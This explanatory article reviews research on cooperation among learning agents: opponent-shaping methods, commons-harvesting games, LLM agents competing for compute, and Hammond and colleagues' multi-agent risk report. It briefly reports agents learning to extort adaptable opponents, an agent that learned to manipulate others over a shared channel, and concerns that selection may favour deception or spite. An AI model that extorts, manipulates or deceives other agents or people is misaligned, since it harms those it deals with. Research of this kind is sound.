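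The researchers tested their explanation in stages. An agent that faces many strategies learns to identify its opponent's strategy and adapt during the game. That makes it vulnerable to extortion, because an opponent can reward it just enough to keep it cooperating while taking most of the benefit. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of an adaptable one learned to extort it. But when two extortionate agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both ended up cooperating.

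These games have two players and no resource to run down. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) brought opponent shaping to Commons Harvest, the related orchard game. The method changes the advantage (how much better an action turned out than expected). For two agents, the new advantage at step $t$ is

$$A^*_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\right)A^2_t$$

where $A^1$ is the agent's own advantage, $A^2$ is the other agent's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the shaping. The sum shows whether things have gone well for the agent so far. Suppose that leaving an apple on the tree has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and 1 for its neighbour, and that $\beta\gamma = 1$. If the sum is 2, the new advantage is −0.5 + 2 × 1 = 1.5, so training encourages restraint. If the sum is −2, the new advantage is −2.5, and training discourages it. The agent learns to be considerate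 only while the relationship is going well.

In the orchard, five copies of the trained agent shared the apples with two greedy visitors. They scored 1.63, on a scale where agents that move at random score 0, and no comparison method scored above 0.94. They also kept more bushes alive for longer. This is the most direct evidence that shaping can protect a shared resource, but the score is for the best of ten trained agents, so a typical one may do worse. Lee and colleagues also could not reproduce the method's published results, although none of their games was a commons.

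### Changing the resource or the group

Designers can change the conditions agents face without changing how they learn. Reducing the number of harvesters prevented collapse in one orchard experiment, and walls with a single entrance let individual agents hold territories. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test games, includes a version where two players are needed to defend a room of apples. Each has to rely on its partner to help guard the door and to harvest with care. The players share a very small commons instead of each holding a private territory, which should make it easier to notice a partner who takes too much.

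Another option is to divide the resource. In HarvestPatch, a game from *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020), apples grow in separate patches, so stripping one leaves the others intact. But the dilemma remains within each patch, because agents benefit from restraint only later, and only if everyone holds back.

Making a shared resource more plentiful can undermine cooperation. *Excessive abundance of common resources deters social responsibility* (2014) describes an evolutionary model in which cooperators give up part of their gains to conserve a common resource. At intermediate levels of abundance, groups with defectors quickly ran out of resources, and cooperators spread into the areas those groups left. When resources were very abundant, defection no longer failed quickly, so defectors took over completely and the tragedy of the commons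 returned.

### Competing for computing power and bandwidth

AI agents may soon compete for resources such as server time, charging points and wireless channels. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) simulated this competition with seven small language models that repeatedly chose whether to use a resource with limited room. An agent scored a point for using the resource when there was room or holding back when too many others tried to use it, and lost a point otherwise. Each model predicted demand from recent rounds, and a separate setting determined whether the agent followed that prediction or did the opposite. In the more sophisticated groups, this setting changed with experience.

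When the resource had room for fewer than about half the agents, groups of varied, learning agents overloaded it more often than the simplest group did. When it had more room, they hardly ever overloaded it. With room for only one agent, a group whose members could also form factions overloaded the resource in 91.5 per cent of rounds.

Johnson concludes that seven electric cars sharing two charging stations should run identical, cheap software. But the comparison favours the simplest agents, which chose independently and at random at a rate set to match the capacity, while the other agents did not know the capacity. With room for one of seven agents, each of the simplest agents tried to use the resource one time in seven, which by chance causes an overload in about 26 per cent of rounds. The result is therefore better evidence for telling agents how often to make requests than for making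 them less intelligent.

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar "race for compute", in which five agents offering services such as image and video generation share one server. Requests that make sense for each agent can together overload the server. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes the opposite mistake, in which agents failed to make full use of a service after its capacity had grown. All of these experiments simulated the resource, so they do not show how often such failures happen in systems that people use.

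Hammond and colleagues give an older example from a real market, involving simpler programs. On May 6, 2010, US shares lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes while automated traders reacted to prices and to one another. Later studies concluded that the programs made the crash worse by exploiting temporary imbalances, but did not cause it. The report suggests remedies that don't require predicting what the agents will learn. Regulators could require automatic pauses when a system behaves abnormally, limit how many agents interact, or stop them from all updating at the same time.

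### Robust skill or aggression?

In their report, Hammond and colleagues worry that developers may favour aggression, deception or spite if they keep the agents that outperform their rivals, or train agents to gain control of a limited resource. They also warn that autocurricula could "run rampant" once AI systems are in use, producing "greater and greater capabilities for ends we do not understand". Their examples include the tool use in hide-and-seek and an agent that learned to manipulate others over a shared communication channel. Two of the report's many co-authors, Joel Leibo and Edward Hughes, also co-wrote the 2019 paper that proposed autocurricula as a source of innovation.

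Selection affects different agents differently. In a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, language models played a social dilemma, and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Groups of Claude models kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time, while cooperation among GPT-4 models started at about 70 per cent and declined. Those models are now obsolete, but the difference suggests that the outcome depends on agents' initial tendencies as well as on selection pressure.

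The optimistic view is that the same pressure produces agents that can deal with many kinds of opponent. Leibo and colleagues see competition as a source of skills that nobody has to design, and conflict within groups as a reason to develop institutions. Weis and colleagues call training against varied opponents "a scalable path to learning cooperative behaviors". In their account, each agent tries to exploit the other, finds that the other can do the same, and learns that cooperation brings more reward, so neither needs to be generous.

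That account depends on the two sides having similar abilities. When Weis and colleagues froze the adaptable agent, its opponent exploited it because it could not resist. Lee and colleagues' agent cooperated with its equal but took advantage of a simpler learner. Developers cannot choose whom such agents will meet after release, so Hammond and colleagues recommend first testing them against many kinds of co-player, including hostile ones.
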